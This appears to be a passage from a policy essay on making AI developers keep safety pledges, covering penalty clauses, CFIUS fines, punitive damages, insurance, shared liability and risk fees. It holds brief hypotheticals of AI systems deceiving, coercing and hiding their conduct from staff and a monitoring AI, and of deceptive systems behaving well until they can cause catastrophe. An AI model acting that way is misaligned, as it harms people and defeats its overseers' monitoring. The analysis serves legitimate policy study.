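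A court that counted the public's loss would be more likely to uphold the payment. Breaking the pledge causes $5 billion of expected harm a year, so a payment of $4 billion looks like a reasonable estimate of that loss. But if the chance of proving a breach fell to one in four, the payment would have to be $8 billion, more than the expected harm. The payment for the $2 billion pledge stays within the expected harm only if the chance of proof is at least 40%. Poor monitoring therefore requires a larger agreed payment, which a court is more likely to strike down.

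Paying in advance doesn't avoid the rule against penalties. In a case described in Masuda Funai's *Freedom of contract goes too far*, an Illinois appeals court treated a multimillion-dollar sum held in escrow as a penalty. California's courts have treated a house buyer's nonrefundable deposit similarly. Daily Journal's *Liquidated damages clauses* explains that a seller who resells for more than the original price has lost nothing, so keeping the deposit would be a penalty.

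The company can't waive its right to object either. Akin Gump's *Parties Cannot Waive California’s Prohibition on Unenforceable Penalties* (2014) describes a borrower who had agreed to an extra charge for late payment and promised not to contest it. After he missed a deadline, the lender obtained a judgment of $58,829.35, of which all but $727.50 was "punitive damages". The charge was unenforceable despite the waiver. An AI company could likewise publicly promise a large payment, get credit for the promise, and challenge it in court after a breach.

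### English law after Cavendish

English courts once enforced promises much like the ones proposed here. By the early 16th century, people commonly secured a promise with a bond, under which they owed a fixed sum unless they performed. The holder could sue for the whole sum without proving a loss. Judges later let the holder recover only its actual loss, and by the 19th century they were refusing to enforce sums out of all proportion to the loss. The UK Supreme Court recounted this history and relaxed the modern rule in *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Talal El Makdessi* (2015).

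Makdessi sold Cavendish a large stake in his advertising group and promised not to compete with it. If he broke that promise, he would lose the remaining instalments of the price, of which his share was up to about $44 million. Cavendish could also buy his other shares at a price that excluded the group's goodwill. He did compete, and the court upheld both terms.

A term is now penal only if it imposes a detriment "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" of the other party in performance. That interest can go beyond compensation, but it cannot be punishment for its own sake. A term is not penal merely because it is meant to deter. If well-advised parties of similar bargaining power negotiated the contract, the court starts from a strong presumption that they were the best judges of what was legitimate. That presumption would normally apply to a contract between two AI developers.

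In the companion case, the court upheld an £85 charge against a motorist who had overstayed in a car park. According to Mondaq's *Cavendish Square Holding BV v Makdessi*, the charge protected, among other interests, the efficient use of the spaces, which benefited the shops and their customers. An agreed sum can therefore protect people outside the contract, at least where their benefit is part of the claimant's business.

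Although an AI developer isn't in business to protect the public from its rivals' models, it could argue that a disaster caused by any developer would turn customers and governments against all of them. The tyre maker Dunlop won a similar argument in 1915 over a contract that made its dealers pay £5 for each tyre they sold below the list price. One such sale cost Dunlop almost nothing, but widespread undercutting threatened its dealer network, so the court allowed the charge.

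The Supreme Court also cites a judge who in 1720 refused to relieve a party from forfeitures that "were never intended by way of compensation, for there can be none". That reasoning suits harms that money can't compensate for, although the case didn't concern public safety. No court seems to have decided whether the risk of a catastrophe could justify a payment of billions to a private party.

Careful wording may avoid the penalty rule in England, where it applies only to payments for breach. A contract could say that the company may release a model without an audit if it first pays $4 billion. If the company never promised the audit, the payment can't be a penalty. But judges look at the substance of a contract as well as its wording, and could still find that the company promised the audit. Also, a company that pays for an option breaks no promise by using it, so it may feel little shame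 in doing so.

### When the promise is made to a government

Governments can justify large sums more easily because they exist partly to protect the public. Around the end of the 19th century, Spain ordered warships from a Scottish yard under a contract that charged £500 a week for late delivery. The yard delivered late and argued that Spain had lost nothing because warships earn no profit. The House of Lords upheld the charge in 1904. Having a weaker navy was a real loss to Spain, even though nobody could put a monetary value on it.

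The Code of Federal Regulations' *Penalties and damages* (2022) lets CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments, include liquidated damages in its agreements. The amount must be a reasonable assessment of the harm to national security that a breach could cause, so it can reflect public harm even if the government would lose no money. The agreement must also allow CFIUS to seek less if the breach is minor.

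A legislature can go further and require a forfeitable bond. In *Clark v. Barnard* (1883), a railway company had given Rhode Island a $100,000 bond to guarantee that it would finish a line by a set date. The company missed the date, and the US Supreme Court let the state keep the whole sum without proving any loss, because a statute had required the bond. A law that made AI developers post such bonds would avoid most of the doubts about private penalties, but it would also make the promise less voluntary.

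### Who could enforce the payment

Rivals understand the technology and have a commercial reason to watch each other. They also have a reason to make false accusations if each breach might bring them $4 billion. Paying the money into a fund for safety research or future victims would remove that incentive, but would also give rivals less reason to sue over real breaches.

If rivals are the only parties to the contract, they can openly release each other from it, or one could quietly choose not to sue in return for the same favour later. The contract could require public notice of any change and the consent of someone outside the industry. That outsider would also need the right to sue if the companies ignored these requirements.

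Antitrust law is a more serious obstacle. Competitors that agree to slow their releases and fine members who go faster look much like a cartel enforcing its quotas. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the US Supreme Court rejected the engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The price-fixing that Dunlop's contract enforced would also be unlawful today.

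An agreement to run the same safety tests is probably easier to defend under antitrust law than one that sets dates or limits computing power, because members can still compete on speed and price. Sending the payments to a charity instead of rivals would also make the agreement look less like a cartel. Alternatively, each company could sign a separate contract with the government, though the companies could still face antitrust liability if they had secretly coordinated the terms. Congress could remove the doubt with an exemption.

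A government has a clear interest in safety and can defend a large agreed sum. But it can decide not to collect, and a new administration may prefer faster development to the money. An independent trustee would be less affected by elections. The trust deed could require it to enforce the promise and forbid it to release the company without a judge's approval. But a single trustee can be timid, badly funded or too friendly with the company.

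Giving many people the right to sue makes the outcome depend less on any one of them. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* applies this approach to a different kind of promise, a developer's offer to reward an AI system for being safe and useful. The AI system can't sue because the law does not treat it as a person, so the developer signs separate contracts with named people whom the system trusts, ideally in several countries. In return, each of them publicly recommends that AI systems work for the developer. If the developer doesn't pay the reward, any of them can sue for what their own contract promises, and each has promised to spend the money as the system wishes.

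One objection to the proposal is that an AI system can't easily tell whether the contracts are real, since the developer controls much of what it sees. This matters less for a public safety pledge, because anyone could read the contracts.

Suppose a developer gave 20 people the right to enforce its audit pledge, and each had an independent 20% chance of suing after a breach. The chance that at least one would sue is almost 99%. That helps only if any one of them can make the company pay the full $4 billion into a common fund. If each could claim only a $200 million share, the company's expected payment would be at most $800 million. A common fund also makes a secret settlement harder, because the company would have to reach a deal with all 20.

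The penalty rule doesn't apply to a promised reward for an AI system's work, because the reward is a price and the named people would sue for it as an ordinary debt. The rule does apply to a payment for a skipped audit, which is owed only on breach, and people who had lost nothing themselves would struggle to justify that payment in an American court. They might do better in England if their contracts stated that the purpose was to protect the public, but that is untested.

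### Proving the breach

A payment triggered by breach requires no proof of harm, so proving the breach matters more. If the chance of proof rises from 50% to 80%, the payment needed to protect the $2 billion pledge falls from $4 billion to $2.5 billion. But if the chance of proof is 50% and an honest company has a 10% chance of being wrongly found in breach, keeping the pledge lowers its chance of paying by only 40 percentage points. The payment must then be $5 billion, and few companies would sign because an honest company would expect to lose $500 million a year through errors.

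Measurable terms reduce both kinds of error. Experts could argue at length about whether a company kept risk "acceptable", but much less about whether it published an approved auditor's report on specified tests at least 14 days before release. The company could follow such a rule to the letter and still release a dangerous model, so the choice of tests matters as much as the precision of the wording.

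The contract can also make the company prove that it complied. The company could owe the payment on a fixed date unless an approved auditor had certified the work. Nobody would then have to discover a hidden breach, because a missing certificate would be enough to trigger the payment. This arrangement depends on the auditor, who may certify falsely to keep a client.

In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. The researchers assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and had others recheck part of their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they inspected polluted less. AI companies could similarly pay into a pool and let a trustee choose the auditor,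 though the improvement might be smaller because AI safety is harder to measure than pollution.

Employees may know about breaches that auditors miss. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in large cases. A reward of even 1% of a $4 billion payment would be $40 million, enough to compensate most engineers for a ruined career. That much could also tempt someone to exaggerate, so the contract should limit rewards to evidence that leads to a finding of breach. It should also exempt reports of breaches from confidentiality agreements.

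Disputes over thresholds are harder to avoid. A company may promise extra safeguards once a model can give serious help to someone building a biological weapon, then say its new model falls just short. Writing a cutoff score on a test into the contract would settle the matter, but AI tests quickly go out of date, and a developer could train its model to score below the cutoff. The parties could instead appoint a panel of experts before any dispute arises, as is often done in large construction contracts. If the company had to apply the safeguards until the panel ruled, it would gain nothing by prolonging the argument.

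Promises about training are especially hard to check because training happens inside private data centres. The think tank IFP recommends that the US government and industry set up a consortium to develop verification technology and coordinate the construction of a fully verifiable data centre. If this worked, a claimant would not have to rely on a developer's own records to check whether it had kept a promise not to start a large training run.

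### How CFIUS enforces its agreements

US rules on foreign investment provide an example of such payments. When a foreign investment creates a security risk, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can negotiate an agreement that requires the companies to reduce it. According to Homeland Security News Wire, these agreements must by law be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The government can penalise a breach without showing that anyone suffered a financial loss.

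T-Mobile, which is German-owned, signed such an agreement in 2018 in connection with its merger with Sprint. CFIUS found that between August 2020 and June 2021 the company failed to prevent unauthorised access to sensitive data and did not promptly report some incidents. In 2024 the committee fined T-Mobile $60 million, its largest penalty ever, according to Reuters' *T-Mobile fined $60 million over data breach, notching top CFIUS penalty* (2024).

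CFIUS concluded that the violations had harmed national security. T-Mobile said that technical problems had affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests, and that the data had never left the law enforcement community, according to Total Telecom's *T-Mobile fined $60m over data security violations*. A private claimant would have had to resolve that disagreement and put a dollar figure on its losses, whereas CFIUS needed only a breach of a material term to impose the fine.

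The rules allowed a penalty of up to the value of the transaction for each violation, and Reuters valued the Sprint deal at $23 billion. T-Mobile's $60 million penalty was only about 0.3% of that value and came at least three years after the violations. A company that expected similar treatment would have little financial reason to spend more than $60 million on keeping its promise.

CFIUS has also punished breaches that are easy to recognise. One company paid $990,000 because it twice failed to keep a statement about its foreign ownership on its website. Another paid $8.5 million after its majority shareholders removed all the independent directors, which left nobody to carry out the security oversight the company had promised. The board committees in the White House Accord could be emptied in the same way, but the Accord requires no payment if that happens.

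In another case, the companies agreed to an $18 million penalty, parts of which CFIUS could waive once they had sold the foreign buyer's stake and taken other corrective steps. Under an AI contract, a company that quickly withdrew an untested model could similarly get back part of its payment. The refund would have to be small, or companies would break their promises and repair the damage only when caught.

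CFIUS imposed only two penalties from its creation in 1975 through 2022, according to the US Treasury's *CFIUS Enforcement*. Before then it relied mainly on changes in behaviour and outside verification, according to Davis Polk's *CFIUS Imposes $1 Million Civil Monetary Penalty for Breach of Mitigation Agreement*. It imposed seven penalties in 2023 and 2024, and its published list shows none since. Penalties may be rare because companies usually comply, or because CFIUS misses breaches or forgives them. It sends a letter instead of imposing a penalty for certain first-time, accidental breaches that did no harm.

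The Treasury raised the maximum penalty in a rule published in the Federal Register (2024). For agreements signed since 26 December 2024, the limit for each violation is the greatest of $5 million, the value of the transaction, and the value of the violator's stake in the American business at the time of either the deal or the violation. The limit can therefore rise with the value of the business. If an AI developer's pledge had a similar limit, a large owner could owe as much as its whole stake is worth. One commenter objected that most breaches come from human error or misunderstood terms, and the Treasury replied that a violation does not always lead to a penalty.

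Companies accept these terms because they want the government to approve their investments. The White House offered no comparable approval to the companies that signed the Accord. But governments control other things that AI developers want, including public contracts, permits for data centres and licences to export chips. In return, governments could ask developers for promises that require a payment if broken.

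## Charging for catastrophic risk through near misses, insurance and shared liability

A payment for breaking a commitment affects only companies that have agreed to it. Four other proposals would make AI companies pay for the danger they create, whatever they have promised. One would charge a company after a small accident, another through insurance premiums, a third when a rival can't cover its own damages, and the fourth before the company trains a model.

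The pledge from the earlier examples is a way to test whether these payments would also make a company keep a particular promise. Keeping the pledge costs $2 billion a year and halves a 1% yearly risk of a $1,000 billion disaster. Under strict liability, a company that can pay only $150 billion would break the pledge, because keeping it reduces expected damages by only $0.75 billion a year.

### Punitive damages after a near miss

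Courts can't collect the full damages after a catastrophe, but they could charge a company for the risk of one after a near miss, while the company can still pay. The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes doing this with punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation.

In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial for a risky drug and can't recruit enough patients honestly. It deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from the staff and from a second AI system that monitors it. A hundred patients each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected loss of $2 billion, so it awards each patient another $20 million, 200 times the compensation.

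Those awards cover the whole expected loss only if a near miss is certain. Otherwise they must be larger, because the company will often create the risk without having a near miss, and so pay nothing. The company with $150 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing $850 billion of harm beyond its assets, an expected loss of $8.5 billion a year. If it also has a 10% chance each year of a near miss, the punitive damages for each near miss must be $85 billion. If the near miss did $1 billion of harm, that is 85 times the compensation.

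With awards of that size, the company expects to pay $8.6 billion a year for near misses and $1.5 billion a year for disasters, which together equal the harm it can expect to cause. If keeping the pledge halves the risk of both, the company saves $5.05 billion a year, so it keeps the pledge.

Weil gives a general formula in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*. With slightly different symbols, a plaintiff's punitive award is

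*N* × (*c* / *C*) × (*e* / *E*)

Here *N* is the expected harm for which nobody could collect damages, *c* is the plaintiff's compensation, and *C* is the compensable harm the company could expect to cause. The last fraction gives more weight to accidents closely linked to the catastrophic risk. In the example, *N* is $8.5 billion, *c* is $1 billion and *C* is 10% of $1 billion, so the award is $85 billion. But Weil also suggests estimating *C* from the harm the system has actually done. That would make *C* $1 billion and the award only $8.5 billion, a tenth of what deterrence requires.

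*N* is the hardest number to find. Weil suggests that, for each route to a catastrophe, evaluators estimate the chance that the system is capable of taking it and the chance that the system would take it if capable. If those chances are 20% and 5%, the risk is 1%. If an expert put the first chance at 2% instead, the award would fall from $85 billion to $8.5 billion.

Trout objects that such estimates would vary widely from court to court, and that companies might find it safer to invest in good lawyers than in safety research. Weil replies that any policy on AI risk needs an estimate, and that a jury, unlike a regulator setting rules in advance, has seen the system fail. But his own method requires the jury to use the probability that a reasonable developer would have estimated before the accident. The jury can therefore use the accident to decide which dangers to examine, but not to raise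 its estimate of how probable they were.

### The limit on punitive damages

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, which plaintiffs could seldom prove against an AI developer. Weil wants to drop that requirement. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he says legislatures are more likely than judges to do so, because judges could not make an exception for AI alone.

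Legislatures can't remove the constitutional limit on punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), an insurer had refused to settle a claim over a car crash, which left its customer facing a judgment far above his coverage. The Utah courts awarded the customer and his wife $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The US Supreme Court rejected the punitive award. It said that few punitive awards well beyond a single-digit multiple of the compensation would satisfy due process, and that when the compensation is already substantial, the limit might be an amount equal to it.

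If punitive damages were capped at nine times the compensation, the near miss in the example would cost the company $10 billion instead of $86 billion. Keeping the pledge would then save the company $1.25 billion a year, which is less than the pledge costs, so the company would break it. The cap would have to be at least 24 times the compensation for the company to keep the pledge. Smaller near misses need larger multiples. If the accident did only $10 million of harm, $85 billion in punitive damages would be 8,500 times the compensation.

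The Court has occasionally accepted a very high ratio of punitive damages to compensation. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages on $19,000 in compensation, and the leading opinion considered how much the defendant's scheme could have cost the plaintiff if it had succeeded. Weil's proposal also counts harm that might have happened. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court limited this to potential harm to the plaintiff and said that juries may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, who would include nearly everyone killed in a pandemic.

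A statute could instead make the company pay the state a civil penalty for creating the risk. The Constitution also forbids excessive fines, but a fine is excessive only if it is grossly out of proportion to the offence, and that comparison need not depend on what a few victims lost. It is unclear whether an $85 billion penalty would pass that test.

### Disasters that give no warning

Near-miss damages also work only if near misses happen. If the yearly chance of a near miss were 5% instead of 10%, the damages for each would have to be $170 billion, more than the company owns. A deceptive system might behave well until it could do enormous harm, leaving no earlier accident to charge for. Weil concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that his proposal would not work for such risks.

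Companies could also make near misses rarer without making disasters less likely. Suppose a filter costing $0.5 billion a year catches most of the clumsy deceptions that lead to lawsuits. It cuts the annual chance of a near miss from 10% to 1% but leaves the chance of a disaster unchanged. By Weil's formula, damages for each near miss should now be $850 billion, but the company can lose only $150 billion. Its expected payments for near misses therefore fall from $8.6 billion to $1.5 billion a year. The company saves $6.6 billion a year after paying for the filter, while the public gains almost nothing.

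Weil acknowledges this danger and addresses it through the weights in his formula. Suppose half of a company's expected compensable harm comes from deceptive behaviour and half from billing errors. Suppose also that halving the deception would halve the catastrophic risk, while halving the billing errors would reduce it by only 10%. Victims of deception would then get five times as much in punitive damages, relative to their losses, as victims of billing errors, so the company would have more to gain from preventing deception.

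The weights help if the company makes its system less deceptive, but they help little if it can cheaply hide the symptoms, as the filter does. Weil sees no strong reason to expect warnings to be missing or suppressed, but if he is wrong, the company pays too little.

Under present law, near-miss damages could help enforce a specific pledge fairly directly. A company that promised a safeguard because it knew of a danger, then skipped it, looks reckless, and recklessness makes it liable for punitive damages. Weil's reform would remove this link between breaking a pledge and owing punitive damages, because the company would owe them for the risk even if it had kept every promise. A pledge would then matter only if it made near misses rarer or persuaded the jury that the risk was smaller. If the pledge halved the risk of disaster but not of near misses, a well-informed jury would cut the award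 from $85 billion to $42.5 billion, but a jury that used the same risk estimate for every model of that kind would not reduce it.

### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

For disasters that give no warning, Weil proposes that legislatures require insurance that grows with a model's dangerous capabilities. Before training a model, a developer would need a policy based on the capabilities it expected the model to have, and before release it would need another based on measured capabilities. A developer that could neither find an insurer nor raise enough money to cover itself could not go ahead.

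A simpler rule than compulsory insurance would require every developer to hold a minimum amount of assets. Shavell's 2005 article compares the two. A company that had to hold $400 billion would have enough to lose that it would keep its whole pledge rather than none of it. But the rule would stop many developers from operating, including small ones whose models could never do $1,000 billion of harm. Shavell makes the general objection that an asset requirement can shut out companies whose work is worth more than the harm it risks.

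With insurance, any company that can afford the premium can enter the market. If premiums equaled expected losses, full cover for the $1,000 billion disaster would cost $10 billion a year for a company that broke the pledge and $5 billion for one that kept it. The $5 billion saving would easily cover the cost of keeping the pledge.

That works only if the insurer can tell whether the company is keeping the pledge. If it can't, it charges the same premium either way, so the company saves nothing by keeping the pledge. The company also loses the $0.75 billion incentive it had without insurance, because the insurer would pay for any disaster. This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. Shavell's case for compulsory insurance is therefore strongest when insurers can observe how careful their customers are.

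No insurer could cover $1,000 billion. Trout (2025) proposes compulsory cover of about $2 billion or more for each of the few leading developers. The table shows how policies of this and other sizes would affect the pledge if insurers priced them perfectly and charged only the expected claims.

| Most the policy would pay ($ billion) | Yearly premium if the company breaks the pledge ($ million) | Yearly premium if it keeps the pledge ($ million) | Discount ($ million) |
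|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 400 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |

No company would spend $2 billion to get a $10 million discount on insurance. Real premiums would be higher, because insurers charge extra for uncertainty. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects them to ask for 6% to 10% of the maximum payout even on policies of a few hundred million dollars. At 10%, a policy with a $2 billion maximum payout would cost $200 million a year, so even if keeping the pledge made the policy free, the company would save only a tenth of what the pledge costs.

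A policy condition is much more powerful than a discount. If the insurer refuses to cover any developer that breaks the pledge, and the law forbids operating without cover, a developer that breaks it loses its business. In the earlier example, the model earned $6 billion a year before safety costs. The developer would rather spend $2 billion on safety and keep the other $4 billion, less the premium, than earn nothing.

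### When insurers make their customers safer

Insurers do impose such conditions. Some cyber insurers refuse to cover companies whose staff log in with only a password, and Trout suggests that AI insurers could require protection against hidden instructions that hijack a model. He also cites research on American drivers who agreed to let their insurers monitor them in return for possible discounts. These drivers were already safer than average, and monitoring made them 30% safer.

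But insurers want to reduce claims, which is not always the same as reducing harm. Trout cites research on cyber insurance that found that insurers hired lawyers who concealed damaging information about security failures. He therefore prefers clear and strict liability, which leaves less room for legal manoeuvring. Under negligence, a single insurer for the whole industry could have a reason to oppose better safety practices, because those practices might raise the standard by which courts judged all its customers.

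Trout uses cases like these to work out when insurers are most likely to reduce harm. Insurers put more effort into a few large customers than into many small ones, and industry insiders told him that policies above roughly $100 million get far more attention. Specialised insurers do better than general ones. Mutuals do best, because their customers own them and keep whatever they save by preventing accidents. A monopoly insurer also has more reason to pay for safety research, since no competitor can use the results to undercut it.

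His proposed insurance mandate follows from these findings and would apply only to the leading developers and to named catastrophic risks. Insurers could not exclude biological weapons or attacks on critical infrastructure, as they otherwise would. The insurer would need a high financial-strength rating. Developers could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because a captive has no independent reason to challenge its parent's decisions. BP used one before the Gulf of Mexico spill.

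Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse to provide much more than $500 million of such cover. He would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurance companies provide the cover jointly if the developers did not. He thinks a broad mandate of about $100 million per policy would achieve little if it allowed exclusions and captive insurers.

The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers could judge how risky an individual AI company is, because cyber insurers have struggled to judge the risk of their own customers. Trout accepts that it would be hard, but replies that insurers could still charge according to a company's size and the industries that use its models. Such premiums would discourage companies from doing too much risky work. But they would not give a company a reason to keep a specific pledge, since a company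 that kept its promises would pay as much as a rival of the same size that broke them.

Even an insurer that could check whether a customer keeps the pledge might not require it, because with $2 billion at stake the insurer would save only $10 million a year in expected claims. A mutual would be asking its own members to spend $2 billion each for that saving. They might still agree, because a condition that binds every member also keeps the careful ones from falling behind the others. The pledge would then depend less on the insurance than on a rule that no leading developer could avoid.

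### The nuclear precedent

The United States has long required nuclear power companies to carry catastrophe insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 capped their liability to the public and set up a system to pay claims below the cap. Operators give up most legal defences after a severe release of radiation, so victims don't have to prove carelessness.

The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of cover for nuclear accidents. Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 participating reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. Together, the layers provide about $15.5 billion, or $16.3 billion with a 5% surcharge. Congress would have to decide whether to pay for anything beyond that.

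The system has never faced a large claim. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The Fukushima disaster in 2011 involved three reactors and has cost the public more than $90 billion. The Congressional Research Service calculates that liability for a similar accident in the United States would be capped at $47.8 billion. Victims might also have to wait for compensation, because each reactor's owner pays at most $24.7 million a year towards an accident, and collecting the full amount at that rate would take nearly seven years.

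The system is a weak financial incentive for safety. The average site pays about $1.5 million a year for the first layer, so even halving the premium would save too little to pay for a major safety improvement. In the second layer, the owner of the reactor that failed pays no more per reactor than careful owners do. Critics call the cap a subsidy because it spares the industry the full cost of its worst possible accidents.

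Much of the pressure on operators comes from inspections instead. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the first layer of coverage, employs nuclear engineers to inspect plants and adjusts premiums based on what they find. A separate mutual insures the plants themselves and requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that also inspects. According to Trout, when one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job. An AI mutual could likewise report a member's broken safety pledge to its board and regulators.

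The effect of insurance on nuclear safety is hard to separate from that of federal regulation, because operators also need a federal licence and must follow detailed rules. Weil considers this a reason not to copy the system for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make reactors safe, but nobody can yet write rules that would do the same for highly capable AI systems. He therefore wants developers to bear the risk of a catastrophe themselves, or through private insurers, to give them a reason to look for new safety methods. Trout replies that a company's assets already cap its liability, so a higher legal cap backed by compulsory insurance would be an improvement.

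### Making rivals pay the shortfall

In the second nuclear layer, careful companies pay for a careless one's accident. Friedman would apply a similar rule to AI, called shared residual liability. If a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other leading developers would have to cover the rest. He takes the idea from state guaranty associations, through which insurers pay when another insurer fails.

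Each developer's share would depend on the risk it posed, which a formula might estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Developers would have to pay for each other's disasters, so each would have a reason to watch the others.

Suppose the company with $150 billion has five rivals, and each could pay at least $200 billion. After a $1,000 billion disaster, the rivals would share the remaining $850 billion, or $170 billion each. If the company keeps its pledge, each rival's expected bill falls from $1.7 billion a year to $0.85 billion. Together they save $4.25 billion, more than twice the cost of the pledge.

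No single rival saves enough to pay for the pledge, though. A rival would also hesitate to spend $1 billion a year on monitoring, because it would get back at most $0.85 billion while the other four benefited for free. If monitoring cost only $0.3 billion, any one of them would gain by paying for it, but each would prefer that another company did. The incentive to free-ride grows with the number of companies, because each one's share of the bill gets smaller.

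The developers could overcome this by acting together. Friedman expects them to agree on safety practices and outside audits, share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour, and form mutual insurers like those of large American law firms. A mutual could give basic cover to members that met minimum standards and more cover to those that exceeded them. If all six companies in the example faced the same risk and could bind one another to the pledge, each would spend $2 billion a year and save about $5 billion.

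Companies could also use a safety agreement to collude, by holding back a faster rival, keeping newcomers out or delaying products to charge more for existing ones. Friedman thinks antitrust law would probably allow genuine cooperation on safety, and suggests an explicit exemption to remove any doubt. An exemption limited to audits and safety tools would leave less room for collusion than one that also covered release dates.

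Sharing the bill could also make the company at fault less careful, but Friedman's main version limits this problem by having the rivals pay only after that company has run out of money. The company therefore still stands to lose all $150 billion. Friedman also considers having the rivals pay earlier, before the company fails, because a failed company might hold valuable safety research, or its staff and technology might end up with someone less careful. If the rivals started paying after the first $50 billion, keeping the pledge would save the company only $0.25 billion a year in damages instead of $0.75 billion. Friedman suggests making the rivals' help a loan that the company must repay.

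Sharing the bill, however large it is, puts no more of the pledging company's own money at stake. Its rivals would have to enforce the pledge, through a contract or a condition of membership in the mutual. The formula for dividing the bill could also reward companies for keeping their pledges. As Friedman describes it, two companies with the same computing power, models and revenue would owe the same share even if only one had kept its pledge. Suppose the formula instead halved the weight of any company that could prove it kept its pledge. If only one of the five rivals could, it would owe a ninth of the $850 billion, or about $94 billion, instead of $170 billion. If three other companies were as dangerous as the one in the example, the discount would save it about $2.3 billion a year, slightly more than the cost of the pledge.

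Sharing liability adds a limited amount of money. Weil estimates that making several parties liable for the same harm would raise the largest payable amount by less than a factor of ten. The other developers' share prices might also collapse after an AI disaster, when they would need to raise the money to pay.

### A government fee for each training run

Collecting payment before any disaster avoids this problem. In his paper on uninsurable risks, Trout proposes a compulsory government programme that would indemnify AI developers by paying for disasters on their behalf. In return, a developer would pay a fee before each large training run. The fee would rise with the expected harm, so it would work much like a tax on risk.

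The government charged nuclear operators for a similar indemnity, but it set the fee by multiplying a plant's maximum power by a fixed number. An operator could lower the fee only by building a smaller plant. To price risk more accurately, Trout would have the government estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do and ask experts how likely it was, including the developers' own staff, who know things that officials don't.

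Nobody can check a forecast of a rare disaster soon enough to reward the people who got it right. Trout therefore relies on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the other experts will answer it. Answers score higher when they turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

Suppose the experts expect 25% of the group to say that a certain disaster has more than a 1% chance of happening, but 40% say so. That answer scores the natural logarithm of 40/25, or about 0.47. The opposite answer, which the group expected from 75% but only 60% gave, scores about −0.22. People tend to think their own opinion is more common than others expect, so they expect an honest answer to score best, as long as most of the others are honest too. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions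 of the group's answers.

Developers would still want to understate the risk, because a higher estimate raises their fee. Trout proposes either making the scoring payments very large or ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. Most of the experts would have no financial interest, and the government would fine collusion and reward whistleblowers. But a developer whose answers don't affect its own fee could be tempted to exaggerate the risk to raise its rivals' fees.

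A more basic weakness is that the method rewards experts for honesty but not for accuracy, because it compares their answers with each other and never with what happens. If all the experts make the same mistake, the fee will be wrong too. The experts also disagree widely. Friedman cites a 2023 survey of more than 2,500 AI experts in which the median estimate of the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event was 5%, while a tenth of the experts put it at 25% or more. Using 25% instead of 5% would make the fee five times larger. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. His best defence is that juries and insurers would also have to estimate these risks, probably with less information.

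Whether the fee would protect a specific pledge depends on the survey questions. In Trout's example, experts estimate how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power, so every developer that trained a model of that size would face the same price. But the experts could also estimate how likely the disaster would be if the developer kept a certain pledge. If their estimates were 1% without the pledge and 0.5% with it, and the developer trained one model a year, the fee for a $1,000 billion disaster would fall from $10 billion to $5 billion. The developer would keep the pledge to get the discount as long as the experts believed that the pledge cut the risk by at least 0.2 percentage points.

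A developer could still get the discount by promising safeguards, then drop them after training. The government could prevent this by making the discount repayable, so that a developer that broke its pledge would owe $5 billion. Unlike damages, the repayment would be due even if no one was hurt.

Trout would spend part of the revenue on safety research, favouring projects that several developers want. Under the matching formula he recommends, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. If one developer gives $4 million, the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the government adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million. The subsidy could make some pledges cheaper to keep, although developers might disguise one company's contribution as several to get more public money.

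For the largest disasters, the fee would be more than most developers could pay. A 1% risk of a $16 trillion disaster like Covid would mean a fee of $160 billion, or $80 billion for a developer that kept the pledge. For human extinction, the government could not pay any claims, so the fee would only discourage developers from taking the risk. A fee that reflected even a small chance of extinction would probably prevent the training run.

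## Court orders and penalties that do not depend on money

A fee that no developer could afford would work like a ban. The law can also forbid the conduct directly, without anyone having to put a price on the harm or find someone who can pay for it.

In 1972, the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed distinguished three ways the law can protect a right. Suppose the residents near a factory have a right to clean air. Under a liability rule, the factory may pollute if it pays damages set by a court. Under a property rule, it may pollute only if the residents sell their right at a price they accept. Under a rule of inalienability, the residents may not sell their right at any price.

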